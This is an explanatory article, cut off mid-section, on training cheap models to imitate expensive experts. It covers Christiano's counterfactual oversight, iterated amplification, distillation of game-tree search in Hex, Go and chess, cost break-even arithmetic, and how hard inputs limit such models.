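# Learning a cheap model of an expensive expert, and weak-to-strong reasoning

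## The expert, the learned model and the argument from cost

Learning a cheap model of an expensive expert is a technique in machine learning, where engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. The expert is a source of good answers that is expensive to consult. Engineers record some of its answers, train a cheaper system to predict the rest, and use that system for the daily work. They have shrunk large models this way since at least 2006. In the 2010s, AI safety researchers adopted the technique for a different purpose, to keep human judgement in charge of machines that make far more decisions than any person could review. A related line of work, weak-to-strong generalization, trains a more capable model with supervision from a less capable one. Weak-to-strong reasoning is the branch of that work in which the more capable model learns to reason through problems.

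The expert is the expensive source of answers that the cheaper system imitates. It may be a person or a program, and its answers may be wrong. An insurance assessor who takes an afternoon to decide whether a policy covers a disputed leak is a human expert. The expert can also be a search procedure, a program that tries many possibilities before settling on one. A chess program on a phone, for example, plays through thousands of continuations before it moves. Or the expert may be a model that is larger than the one people can afford to run, or that reasons at greater length. For example, a chatbot asked which of several phone tariffs would have been cheapest last year might write a page of sums before its one-line answer. That page is a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model (a program trained to continue text) writes before its answer, and every word of it takes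 computing time.

The learned model is the cheaper system trained to replace the expert. A training program gives the model an input and compares its output with the expert's answer to that input, which is called a label. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the output would have been slightly closer to the label. It repeats this many times. For the insurer, the input is a claim file and the label is the assessor's verdict on it.

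The input distribution is how often each kind of input occurs. If an insurer receives eighty claims for burst pipes for every claim for subsidence, a model trained on its old files has eighty times as many examples of burst pipes to learn from. The input distribution in actual use can come to differ from the one in training. For example, a dry summer brings a higher proportion of subsidence claims than the old files contain.

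Engineers call the training "distillation" when the expert is a model or a slower procedure. They call the expert the "teacher" and the learned model the "student."

### The human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano gave the idea an unusually clean form for human experts while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), written for the Future of Life Institute, profiles him and his project, "Counterfactual Human Oversight", which aimed to combine the safety of human control with the efficiency of an autonomous machine.

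In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano considers a machine that trades assets, operates heavy machinery or fights a war. In the familiar arrangements, the machine runs unsupervised, follows a person's instructions, or acts while a person watches and can override it. He adds another arrangement, in which the machine almost never asks anyone what to do but acts on what it expects a person would have told it.

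Each time the machine that trades assets needs a judgement from its overseer, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one time in 100,000. On heads, it sends the overseer the case with the relevant context, and the overseer replies, possibly long after the trade has gone through. On tails, it sends nothing. Either way, it predicts what the overseer would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction as though the overseer had said it. The learned model therefore makes every decision, and the coin only selects the few that the overseer labels. Over a million trades, the overseer would label about ten on average.

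In another post, *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano describes a variant that consults the expert more often and uses the reply differently. A question-answering program requests his help with probability 1% and uses it. In the other 99% of cases, it predicts what he would have said.

"Counterfactual" refers to the prediction of what the overseer would have said if the system had asked. Christiano argues that, so long as the predictor cannot foresee the coin, this is an ordinary conditional prediction of what the overseer will say given heads, and does not require knowledge of a world that never came about. Any useful predictor has to make predictions of that kind. Christiano also notes in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that the unpredictable coin formally guarantees that the labelled cases do not differ noticeably from the rest.

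Christiano gives three reasons for a machine to consult its human overseer only rarely. Human time is expensive, and one person can oversee many machines at once if each rarely needs an answer. Human answers are also slow, and a machine may have to act in seconds when its overseer needs minutes or hours. Finally, a person who reviews very few cases can think about each of them for much longer, and so makes fewer mistakes. In Kumar's profile, Christiano says that a good evaluation might take several hours for a decision the machine made in one second. The profile compares this to an amateur studying a stronger player's chess move, who won't learn much in a few minutes but may have gone through every alternative after a few hours.

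The learned model therefore predicts the verdict of an overseer with plenty of time, a verdict that no overseer working at the machine's pace would reach. Because the overseer can reply late, it could even be a committee or, in Christiano's extreme example, a democracy.

Christiano argues that a person should be involved because rules written by engineers misfire. A trading system programmed to buy whatever will be worth more tomorrow may buy an asset that the authorities have frozen, or make a purchase with ethical or legal repercussions. A predictor of human judgement can flag such a purchase because a person would have objected to it, even if no one foresaw the objection.

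He also explains why the probability should not fall to zero. An overseer called on once a century would forget the job, though he considers this a very weak constraint because one person can review a few decisions a day on behalf of thousands of machines. The need for labels is a stronger constraint. A sophisticated system could get by with very few because it could draw on everything else it knows about people. For example, it could infer, without a training example of dropped boxes, that someone who asks it to be careful with the boxes will object to a plan that drops the boxes. A weak system may have to consult its overseer regularly.

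The post is a proposal and reports no experiment, and Christiano says outright that nothing guarantees predictors good enough for the job. He suggests a test in which the circumstances of a decision are recorded and people deliberate about it at length. The test compares how well the AI and a person deciding on the spot predict the outcome of that deliberation. He thinks even a weak AI predictor might predict better than the person when decisions are made quickly or under emotional pressure. That would undercut much of the objection to automated decisions, because the person the machine replaces would not have deliberated carefully either.

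The coin makes the arrangement look stranger than it is. In the usual workflow, as *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes it, engineers collect and label data, train a system and deploy it, and if the world changes they go on labelling a small fraction of the new inputs and retrain. Counterfactual oversight does the same with a random choice of which inputs to label. Dai (2019) put the equivalence into the title of a post about a close relative of the scheme, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. ("Online" here means that training continues during use.)

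### From model compression to iterated amplification

The engineering side of the idea is older, going back to 2006, when Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced model compression. Their teacher was an ensemble, a collection of models whose predictions are combined. Ensembles tend to be accurate, but they are slow because every member has to run. As Ba and Caruana describe it in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, the method passes unlabelled data through the ensemble and trains a small neural network on the resulting scores instead of the original labels. The small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters and were often as accurate as the ensembles.

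Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed this further and named it distillation. They draw an analogy with insects, which have a larval form suited to extracting energy from the environment and a quite different adult form suited to travel and reproduction. Training can be slow and use enormous amounts of computation, but a model that serves many users has to respond quickly and use little computation, so there is no reason to use the same model for both.

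Their technical contribution concerns what the student learns from. A network that sorts images into classes first computes a score *z* for each class, the logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. Ba and Caruana give an example with logits of 10, 20 and 30. At *T* = 1 the top class gets a probability of about 0.9999, so a student learns little beyond which class is most likely. At *T* = 20 the same logits give roughly 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, so the student can also learn that the teacher ranked the middle class well above the bottom one. The relative probabilities of the wrong classes are informative. For a picture of a BMW, the teacher gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one far higher than it gives "carrot". Hinton and colleagues call the softened probabilities soft targets. The student trains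 at the high temperature and uses *T* = 1 afterwards.

They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way, without any of the large network's safeguards against overfitting, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In speech recognition, they distilled ten models into one. A single model trained in the ordinary way classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly, the ten models together 61.1%, and the distilled model 60.8%. The distilled model kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain and needed a tenth of the computation to run.

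In these cases the teacher already existed and the engineers wanted a smaller copy. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds the teacher out of the model being trained, for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. A person *H* receives a hard question, breaks it into subquestions, passes each to a copy of the current model *X*, and combines the replies. The composite, written Amplify^H(*X*), is slow but should do better than *X* alone. *X* then trains to predict the composite's answer directly, without the subquestions. A better *X* makes a better composite, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines one version as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who can consult that model.

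To reduce the person's workload, Christiano and colleagues also train a model, *H′*, to predict the person's own moves (which subquestion to ask, how to combine the replies), and use *H′* in the person's place when they generate training data for *X*. They tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. *H* answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per problem, whereas learning the same problems directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But *H* was a hand-written algorithm in these experiments, and Christiano and colleagues say clearly that the results don't show whether people can break up interesting real tasks in this way. *X* was also always less accurate than the composite it was learning from.

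Christiano and colleagues call the training step supervised learning, and later expositions call it distillation. One of these, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, gives two conditions for it to be worthwhile. If amplification raises ability by *a* and distillation lowers it by *d*, a round of both is useful only if *a* is greater than *d*. Distillation is also normally worth doing only if the amplified system takes more resources to run than the distilled one, because otherwise it only produces a worse version of the amplified system.

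In Expert Iteration, a closely related method that has produced strong players of Hex, Go, chess and shogi, a search procedure fills the role of the composite. The search finds good moves, and a network learns to propose them without the search. Christiano and colleagues point out that a game has an external objective for the search to optimise, whereas in iterated amplification the objective is defined only by how the person splits questions and combines answers.

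Learned stand-ins for human judgement are now routine in training language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on human feedback, but the systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person comment on all of it would have been prohibitively expensive. They therefore trained a model to predict the feedback and used its predictions as the reward. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) are still trying to reduce this expense. The algorithm in their *Efficient Exploration at Scale* updates such a reward model as people's choices come in, with the aim of needing fewer of them.

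### The argument in four premises

The common reasoning behind these methods runs as follows.

1. One answer from the expert costs far more than one run of a trained model.
2. On the inputs that actually occur, some cheaper procedure gives nearly the same answers as the expert.
3. Training can find such a procedure from few labels, relative to the number of times people will use the result.
4. Where the learned model's answer differs from the expert's, the difference is tolerable or someone can catch it.

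In the first premise, cost includes delay. A trading system that waits an hour for its overseer loses the trade, whatever the overseer charges. We can calculate how many times the learned model must be used to recover the cost of the labels and training.

Premises 2 and 3 are separate claims, because a procedure that takes little compute can exist without anyone being able to find it. Ba and Caruana give an example from speech recognition. A network with a single main layer of about 8,000 units got 23.1% of speech sounds wrong when it trained on the original labels. A network of about the same size got 21.6% wrong when it trained on the scores of an ensemble, whose own error rate was 18.5%. A small network was therefore capable of the better performance, but the training methods of the day could not achieve it from the original labels. Premise 2 also covers only the inputs that occur, so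 it may become false if the input distribution changes.

As for premise 3, a teacher that is a program can label as many inputs as its owner will pay to run, but with a human expert the labels are the bottleneck. *Efficient feedback*, also by Christiano, draws on two standard lines of research: active learning, which spends human effort on the cases most likely to be informative, and semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labels with a lot of unlabelled data. The post *AI control on cheap* concedes that counterfactual oversight makes training data more expensive to gather, which could be a significant part of a system's total cost. Its author's best guess is that this extra cost can be made minimal.

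Premise 4 allows a wrong answer if the error is tolerable or is caught in time. Mishearing a word in a voice search is tolerable because the user can repeat it. If a crane misjudges a load, the premise holds only if a person or a device detects the error in time, and that detection costs money.

People who find the argument convincing do not always say which of two conclusions they draw from it. The modest conclusion is that a learned model provides most of the expert's value at less cost. The strong conclusion is that it provides the same reliability at less cost. Reliability here means how rarely a system fails on the inputs that matter, including rare ones, and whether it signals when it may fail. The distilled speech model supports the modest conclusion for voice search but not the strong one, because the averages of 60.8% for the student and 61.1% for the teacher do not show which slices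 of audio the student got wrong or whether the teacher would have got them right. The strong conclusion also requires premise 4 to hold on rare inputs, which barely affect an average.

Christiano's claims for the counterfactual loop depend on how well the predictor understands people. If it understands them very well, he thinks the arrangement may be better than having a real person in the loop, because the imagined overseer has longer to think. If it understands them poorly, he expects it to make errors that a real overseer would have caught, and claims only that it will not fail because its preferences differ from the overseer's. He is similarly careful about iterated amplification. In a comment printed in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, he corrects the suggestion that the method should prevent catastrophic mistakes, writing that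 it is meant to avoid intentional catastrophic actions.

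## Why a learned model can cost less than the expert

To build a learned model, engineers first buy labels from the expert and pay for training. They recover this money gradually, because each run of the model costs less than the expert would have charged. Whether they save money overall depends on how much more expensive the expert is than the model (premise 1 of the argument above) and on how many labels the training needs relative to the number of later uses (premise 3).

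### The break-even point

Suppose engineers buy *m* labels at a cost of *C* each, spend *K* on training, and then pay *c* whenever the model runs. After *N* uses they have spent *mC* + *K* + *cN*. The expert would have charged *CN* for the same answers. The two sums are equal when

N = (mC + K) / (C − c)

and from then on the model is the cheaper choice.

Suppose an insurer pays an assessor $20 for each verdict on a claim. It buys 10,000 verdicts and spends $50,000 on training, for a total of $250,000, and gets a model that costs one cent per claim. Each use saves $19.99, so the insurer recovers its outlay after about 12,500 claims. That takes three months at 50,000 claims a year, but more than six years at 2,000 a year, and by then the claims may be quite different from those the model was trained on.

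Doubling the model's running cost to two cents would raise the break-even point by only about six claims. The cost of labels matters far more. When *c* is tiny, the break-even point is roughly *m* + *K*/*C*, here 10,000 plus 2,500 claims. If someone has to buy the labels, the model must therefore handle more cases than the expert labeled before it pays for itself. If the insurer already has 10,000 verdicts on file, it only has to recover the training cost, which takes about 2,500 claims.

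*K* is easy to underestimate. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a strong chess program on rented computers for $43.20, but that figure covers only the final run, not the experiments that led to the recipe. The formula also gives the model's answer the same value as the expert's, and it includes delay only if someone puts a price on waiting. The expense of sending some inputs back to the expert raises *c*.

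### Where the saving comes from

When the expert is a program, a learned model mostly saves computation. A chess search starts almost from nothing in each new game, even if it reaches a position very similar to one it has already searched. Training a network stores some of the search's work in the network's parameters, where it helps with later positions that resemble the old ones. Researchers call this amortization, after the accounting practice of spreading the price of a machine over the years of its use. *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues, 2019) uses the word for training a network on the values a search has computed, so that later searches can start from them.

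The learned model can also skip the steps the expert took to reach its answer. In the board-game experiments in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), the expert simulates 10,000 games before each move, and the record used for training takes up less than a kilobyte. The network learns from that record without reproducing the games. Similarly, a model of the insurance assessor would give a verdict without the letters and phone calls that the assessor needed. This works only if the claim file already contains enough information to predict what the letters and calls would reveal.

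A model can be smaller still if its task is narrower than the expert's. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to predict which move a human player will make. Its smallest main model has 5 million parameters and predicts 55.4% of moves correctly. GPT-3.5, an older general-purpose language model listed there for comparison, has 175 billion parameters and predicts 53.7% correctly. GPT-3.5 can also do many other tasks, such as writing a cover letter, but predicting chess moves doesn't require those abilities.

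Human experts are expensive for a different reason, which is that an hour of skilled labour costs much more than an hour of computing. A model would therefore be cheaper even if it did as much work as a person. Braun's machine, with eight graphics processors, rented for $0.72 an hour. It can also run at any time of day, and its operator can rent a second one when the queue gets long.

### Copying a search

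Board games provide the best evidence on both premises, because researchers can set how much work the expert does. The expert is usually Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by trying out continuations. In each trial, or simulation, it follows one line of play, favoring moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it estimates who is winning, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or by using a neural network. It then records the result for every move along the line. After a set number of simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often. Doubling the number of simulations roughly doubles the work.

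In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search Planning*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014) used a neural network to copy a search program that played Atari video games. Such programs outscored the neural networks of the time but were far too slow to play in real time, so the researchers ran the search in advance and trained the network to predict its moves. The network was fast enough, but Anthony and colleagues point out that it fell well short of the search even with 800,000 moves to learn from.

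Anthony and colleagues did better with Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. They trained one network in the manner of Guo and colleagues, with only the chosen move as the label. For another, the label was the share of the simulations that the search had spent on each move. If *n*(*s*) is the number of simulations from position *s*, *n*(*s*,*a*) the number that began with move *a*, and π(*a*|*s*) the probability that the network gives to that move, training reduces

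−Σ_a [n(s,a) / n(s)] log π(a|s)

Suppose the search spends 4,900 of its 10,000 simulations on one move and 4,800 on another. If the label is only the chosen move, the runner-up counts as a plain mistake. The shares of simulations, like soft targets, show that the two moves are almost equally good, so training on these shares penalises confusing the moves only lightly and puts more weight on positions where one move stands out.

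When each network was trained on 100,000 positions, the one with the chosen-move labels failed to predict the search's move 47.0% of the time, and the one with the shares failed 47.7% of the time. The network with the shares was still stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13, so its disagreements with the search evidently did less harm. A 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%.

Adding 300,000 positions from the network's own games, each labelled by the search, then gained the network another 120 points. The final network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. In this case, one run of the network replaced 10,000 simulations, and 400,000 labels were enough to train it.

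Hamrick and colleagues showed that training on shares has its own weakness. When a search runs only a few simulations, the counts mostly reflect which actions it happened to try, and a network trained on them may steer the next search back to the same bad moves. Their toy task had a chain of 11 states with 100 possible actions in each, most of which could end the attempt. With small searches, a program trained on the counts had trouble retaining which actions were safe, while one trained on the search's value estimates for each action coped in most versions of the task. With large searches, both succeeded. So when the expert can do only a little computation for each label, it helps to record its value estimates for the options it rejected.

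### The same network with and without search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) applied the method to Go. Its program, AlphaGo Zero, played against itself using search and trained its network to predict the search's move probabilities and the winner. With search, the program reached a rating of 5,185. The network alone reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui. The trained network could therefore play Go very well with a single run per move, but it was still rated more than 2,000 points below the full program.

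Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, estimated how much search extra training can replace in Hex. Ten times as much computation in training let a player cut its search at each move to about a fifteenth without getting weaker, until there was almost no search left to cut. At that rate, the larger training run adds nine times the original training computation and saves fourteen-fifteenths of the search computation. It reduces total computation if the program would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times its original training computation on search over its lifetime. Longer training therefore makes sense for a program that serves millions of players, but not for one that plays a single tournament. Jones used small boards, and we shouldn't expect the same rate in other games.

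The largest experiment is in chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to copy Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, which chooses moves by search. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second scoring each legal move in positions from ten million games on Lichess, an online chess site. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025), which reused the data, gives the labelling time as about 1.5 seconds for each of some 528 million positions. Labelling them all would take one processor about 25 years. If the network saves the same 1.5 seconds per position, it must choose a move in more than 528 million positions, or about ten million games' worth, to save more computing time than the labelling alone took.

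Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski note in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) that the resulting player was rated 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess but 2,299 in a tournament against other programs. They avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because none of the networks has played at the slow time controls where people earn that title. The player also looks ahead a little. It runs the network once for each legal move, about thirty times in a typical position, and picks the move with the best score.

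Braun measured what search adds to a single small network. The network has 6.32 million parameters and learned by playing against itself with search for two and a half days. Braun then distilled it into a student with about 470,000 parameters and played both against Stockfish at fixed limits.

| Searches per move | Full network | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,658 | not rated |
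| 100 | 2,456 | not rated |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | not rated |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

The first hundred searches add about 800 rating points, and the last 90,000 add 137. Each rating comes from a 100-game match and depends on an older calibration of Stockfish, so the table is more reliable for comparing its rows than for predicting how the program would do against people or the other programs in this section.

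The table also shows that a student can keep a lot of strength with 13.4 times fewer parameters. But running time does not fall in proportion to the number of parameters. Braun tested an earlier student, 13.2 times smaller than its teacher, in more detail. With 64 searches each, the student was 291 points weaker. In the time the teacher needed for 64 searches, the student could make only 186, and it was still 166 points behind. It matched the teacher with 850 searches, about as many as it could have made in that time if speed depended only on arithmetic. Overheads such as managing the search tree accounted for the shortfall. Another, larger student trailed its teacher by 176 points with 25 searches each and by 258 with 250 each, so extra search did not make up for imperfect copying.

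The computation needed for a label depends partly on how long the engineer lets the expert work on it. Braun's program picked the same move with 600 searches as with 10,000 in only 72.4% of positions. Deeper searches give better labels, but fewer of them for the same computation. Braun began with 300 searches per move and raised the number as the network improved. He also tried a predictor that gave more searches to positions that seemed to need them. This brought the labels closer to those of a deep search for about the same total computation, but the networks trained on them were 60 to 100 points weaker. Braun suggests that a label that is easy to get right may add little to what the network has already learned.

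### What is wrong with copying a search

Miłosz and colleagues argue that a network that will play without search should not simply imitate one that searches. They started from the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program second only to Stockfish in many computer tournaments. Leela's network learns from self-play games in which search picks every move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). It then normally guides another search.

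Miłosz and colleagues find two faults in this training when the network plays without search. The search's visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move for a player who cannot search. For example, a sacrifice may be right only for a player who will calculate the follow-up at the next move. The training positions also come from games between players who search, so they differ from the positions a weaker player reaches without search. This problem recurs throughout imitation learning.

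To fix this, they had the network play itself without search and trained it on the results. To keep it from settling on a single line of play, they penalised it for abandoning moves that the original network had rated as plausible. After 2,000 training steps, the best version was 16.6 ± 8.3 points stronger than the original. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% in the best version with this penalty.

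Correcting these faults has so far gained very little compared with the 1,593 points that search added in Braun's program. Two thousand steps is a short run, and a longer one might gain more, but most of the benefit of search must come from something other than correcting these faults.

The mistakes that further training corrected show what the network had already learned. When the original network chose wrongly, it ranked the right move second 71% of the time, and further training corrected 29% of those mistakes. It corrected none of the mistakes in the 390 positions where the original had given the right move a probability below 5%. Sandmann and colleagues found something similar inside a smaller Leela network. According to Miłosz and colleagues, its middle layers often computed the winning move, but its last layer replaced it with a safer one.

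Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8% of unseen puzzles, more than any other version, but lost 258 Elo points. Training on labels for difficult, instructive positions improved puzzle solving but made play much worse in the positions between them. An engineer who buys labels only for interesting cases to save money runs the same risk.

### When the expert is a person

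None of the game results would be affordable if people had to be paid for the labels. At $20 a label, the 400,000 labels in the Hex experiment would cost $8 million, and labels for the 528 million chess positions would cost more than $10 billion. When the expert is a person making careful judgements, premise 3 has to hold with far fewer labels than any of these networks used.

Sometimes the labels already exist because people produced them for other reasons. Monroe and colleagues trained their predictor of human moves on fast games that people had played on Lichess for fun, and the largest version predicts 57.1% of moves correctly. But these moves were quick decisions. Players might have moved differently with several hours to think, and Lichess has no record of what hundreds of thousands of players would do with that much time.

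Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) addressed this difficulty in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They proposed collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and training a model to predict the slow ones from both. A person might give a first impression after thirty seconds, and only occasionally spend hours on a case. In the insurance example, again with invented prices, 2,000 careful verdicts at $20 and 16,000 first impressions at 50 cents would cost $48,000 instead of $200,000. With the same training cost, the model would pay for itself after about 4,900 claims instead of 12,500. This works only if first impressions help to predict considered verdicts. If they are wrong in the same direction whenever a case is difficult, training on 16,000 of them will strongly reinforce that error in the model.

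Evans and colleagues built two tasks to test the idea. In one, people made rough numerical estimates by breaking a question into parts, and in the other they judged whether statements by politicians were true. The researchers tried several standard prediction methods on 25,174 judgements from more than 800 people. The experiment did not settle the question, and Evans and colleagues say that the data have serious limitations and that a good test would need more work.

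Neither the game experiments nor this one shows that a few slow human labels are enough to train a model that predicts an overseer well. This is the weakest part of the case for saving money on human experts, and it matters a lot for Christiano's proposal, which relies on an overseer's slow verdicts on a handful of cases. Any model that did predict such an overseer well would save both money and time.

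### When the labels go out of date

The break-even formula assumes that old labels stay useful. Mészáros and colleagues tested what happens when the inputs change. Before training a network to imitate Stockfish, they removed the 0.43% of positions that had more pieces of one kind than a game starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops of the same side on the same colour of square. The network's move matched Stockfish's first choice 56.3% of the time on ordinary positions and about 30% of the time on the kinds of position they had removed. On boards with up to 15 white knights, it matched only 2.0% of the time, although nine in ten of its moves were still legal.

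The network lost more accuracy on some unfamiliar positions than on others. On puzzles with the same unfamiliar features, it found Stockfish's move almost as often as on ordinary puzzles (67.7% against 70.5%). In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces at the start, it matched Stockfish's first choice in only 22.7% of starting positions. But such positions allow many good moves, and 88.8% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's top ten. Stockfish handles all of these positions without new training because it works out each one from the rules. To improve the network on them, its owner would need more labels from Stockfish.

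Every new round of labels has its own break-even point. Suppose the insurer in the example has to buy 2,000 new verdicts and spend $10,000 on retraining whenever its claims change. Each round costs $50,000 and pays for itself after about 2,500 claims. An insurer with 50,000 claims a year recovers the cost of an annual round after about 5% of the year's claims. If it has only 2,000 claims a year, it loses money on each annual round and should keep the assessor.

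### Adding search to the learned model

In most of these experiments, adding search to the trained model improves it a great deal, which suggests that training did not transfer all of the expert's effort into the model. Anthony and colleagues put their Hex network back into the search that had trained it, using the network to choose which moves to try first, and the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. Braun's result is harder to reconcile with the claim that a model absorbs the expert. His network learned from searches of 300 to 600 simulations per move, yet without search it is about 800 points weaker than it is with only 100 simulations per move.

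However, the expert in these programs improves along with its student. The Hex network matched the plain search it was copying, and the stronger expert appeared only afterwards, when the network began to guide the search. Expert Iteration repeats this cycle on purpose. In Braun's program, too, every improvement in the network improves the search it has to imitate, so the network is always some way behind. But this cannot fully explain the gap, since Braun's network still gains so much from a hundred simulations. The next section explains why some positions are hard to answer quickly.

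Search does not improve every learned copy of an expert. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a small network on Stockfish's moves from 100,000 games. It rated 1,467 in a tournament in which Stockfish rated 2,689. Adding search with 100 simulations per move barely changed its rating, to 1,469. Search depends on reliable estimates of who is winning in the positions it reaches, and the network that made those estimates was poor, rating only 1,078 when it chose moves by itself.

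Keeping some of the expert's steps in the training data worked better. Another model of the same basic design learned to predict Stockfish's move and its predicted continuation, including both moves and positions, and refined the whole line over several passes. It reached a rating of 1,995. Predicting the future moves without the positions between them made performance worse. Dropping the expert's steps therefore weakens the model, but keeping them requires more computation because the better model runs up to twenty passes for each move.

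A model that learns to do only part of the expert's work can still save most of the computation. In Hex, the network made each simulation take twice as long. Plain search with twice as many simulations wins 56% of games against the original search, while search with the network wins 97%. If every doubling helped as much, plain search would need about fourteen doublings, or more than 16,000 times the work, to play as well as search with the network. This rough extrapolation probably underestimates the work needed, because in Braun's figures each increase in search adds less than the one before.

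## Typical inputs and hard inputs

Whether a cheaper procedure can nearly match the expert (premise 2 of the argument from cost) depends on the inputs. Typical inputs make up most of actual use. The premise may fail on hard inputs, where a quick answer differs from the one the expert reaches with full effort, as in chess positions where a network needs search to find the right move. A cheap model can replace the expert only if hard inputs are rare or if mistakes on them do little harm.

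### Four meanings of "hard"

People call an input hard because it is rare, because it takes the expert a lot of work, because the learned model tends to get it wrong, or because a wrong answer would do great harm. These properties often occur together, but each can occur without the others, as it can among an insurer's claims.

A claim for a pipe that burst on 29 February is rare, but the assessor and the model both treat it like any other burst pipe, and the sum is small.

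Claims for small ceiling stains take the assessor a long time, because she has to ring the neighbour upstairs and wait for a plumber's report. But they arrive every day and involve little money, and she approves nearly all of them. A model that approves them without these checks will almost always match her decision.

Customers often tick the wrong box on a form, cross it out and tick another. The assessor sees at a glance what they meant. A model that reads the scanned form may count both ticks and get a small payment wrong.

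Every winter, hundreds of families claim the cost of a hotel room because their heating has failed. The policy plainly covers this, so the assessor and the model both approve these claims at once. But mistakenly refusing one could leave a baby in a freezing house.

Premise 2 depends on how often the model gets inputs wrong. The expert's workload matters because it determines how much money the model saves. The ceiling stains are the best case for automation because the assessor's full effort is expensive and hardly ever changes the answer.

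### Average-case and worst-case difficulty

Computer scientists distinguish how hard a problem is on its worst inputs from how hard it is on average over inputs drawn from some distribution. The standard example is satisfiability. A formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each require at least one of several conditions to hold, such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl". The problem is to find out whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 choices. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

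That is a statement about the worst case, and most random formulas are much easier. Suppose every clause has three conditions on randomly chosen variables. Each clause then rules out an eighth of all the choices, so a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses has on average

2^n × (7/8)^m

solutions. With 100 variables and 300 clauses the average is about five trillion, and a program soon finds one. With 600 clauses it is about 0.00002, so almost no formula has a solution, and programs can usually prove this fairly quickly at that size. The slow formulas lie in a narrow band around 4.27 clauses per variable, where roughly half of them have a solution. There a program often has to fill in most of the variables before it discovers that a choice it made early on was wrong.

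Suppose the expert is a program that searches until it is certain, and the fast procedure answers "solvable" if the ratio of clauses to variables is below 4.27. The fast procedure agrees with the search on almost every random formula outside the band, but does little better than chance inside it. Premise 2 therefore holds for someone whose formulas rarely fall in the band, but not if all of them do.

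The division also fails on formulas that would hardly ever come up at random. Suppose a solvable formula has 100 variables and 292 clauses, and we add the eight clauses that rule out every combination of values for three of the variables. The formula now has no solution, but it has only three clauses per variable, so the division still gives the answer "solvable". A search program could easily detect the contradiction, so an input that the division gets wrong need not take the expert much computation.

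### Learning to reason

Khardon and Roth (1997), in *Learning to reason*, built a theory of reasoning that uses this dependence on the distribution. In the traditional approach, a reasoning system has a set of formulas that describe the world and must decide whether a given statement follows from them. Deciding this is as hard as satisfiability, because the statement follows only if no possible situation satisfies the formulas and violates the statement. In Khardon and Roth's approach, the system first learns from contact with the world and then has to answer queries well, but it does not have to produce a correct set of formulas.

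For example, someone asks whether every claim for a frozen pipe dates from winter. A traditional system would try to derive the answer from rules about temperature, insulation and the calendar. A simple learner could instead keep 1,000 past claims and look through them for an exception, answering "yes" if it finds none. If exceptions make up a share ε of the claims that occur, the chance that *m* randomly chosen claims contain none is

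(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm)

With 1,000 claims, the learner would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing an exception that occurs in 1% of cases, and about a 90% chance of missing one that occurs in 0.01% of cases.

The number of possible queries matters much less. With only about 1,840 claims, the learner has a 99% chance of catching every exception that occurs at least 1% of the time, across a million different queries. It is reliable on statements that are always true or that fail fairly often, but not on statements with very rare exceptions, which it cannot tell from those that are always true.

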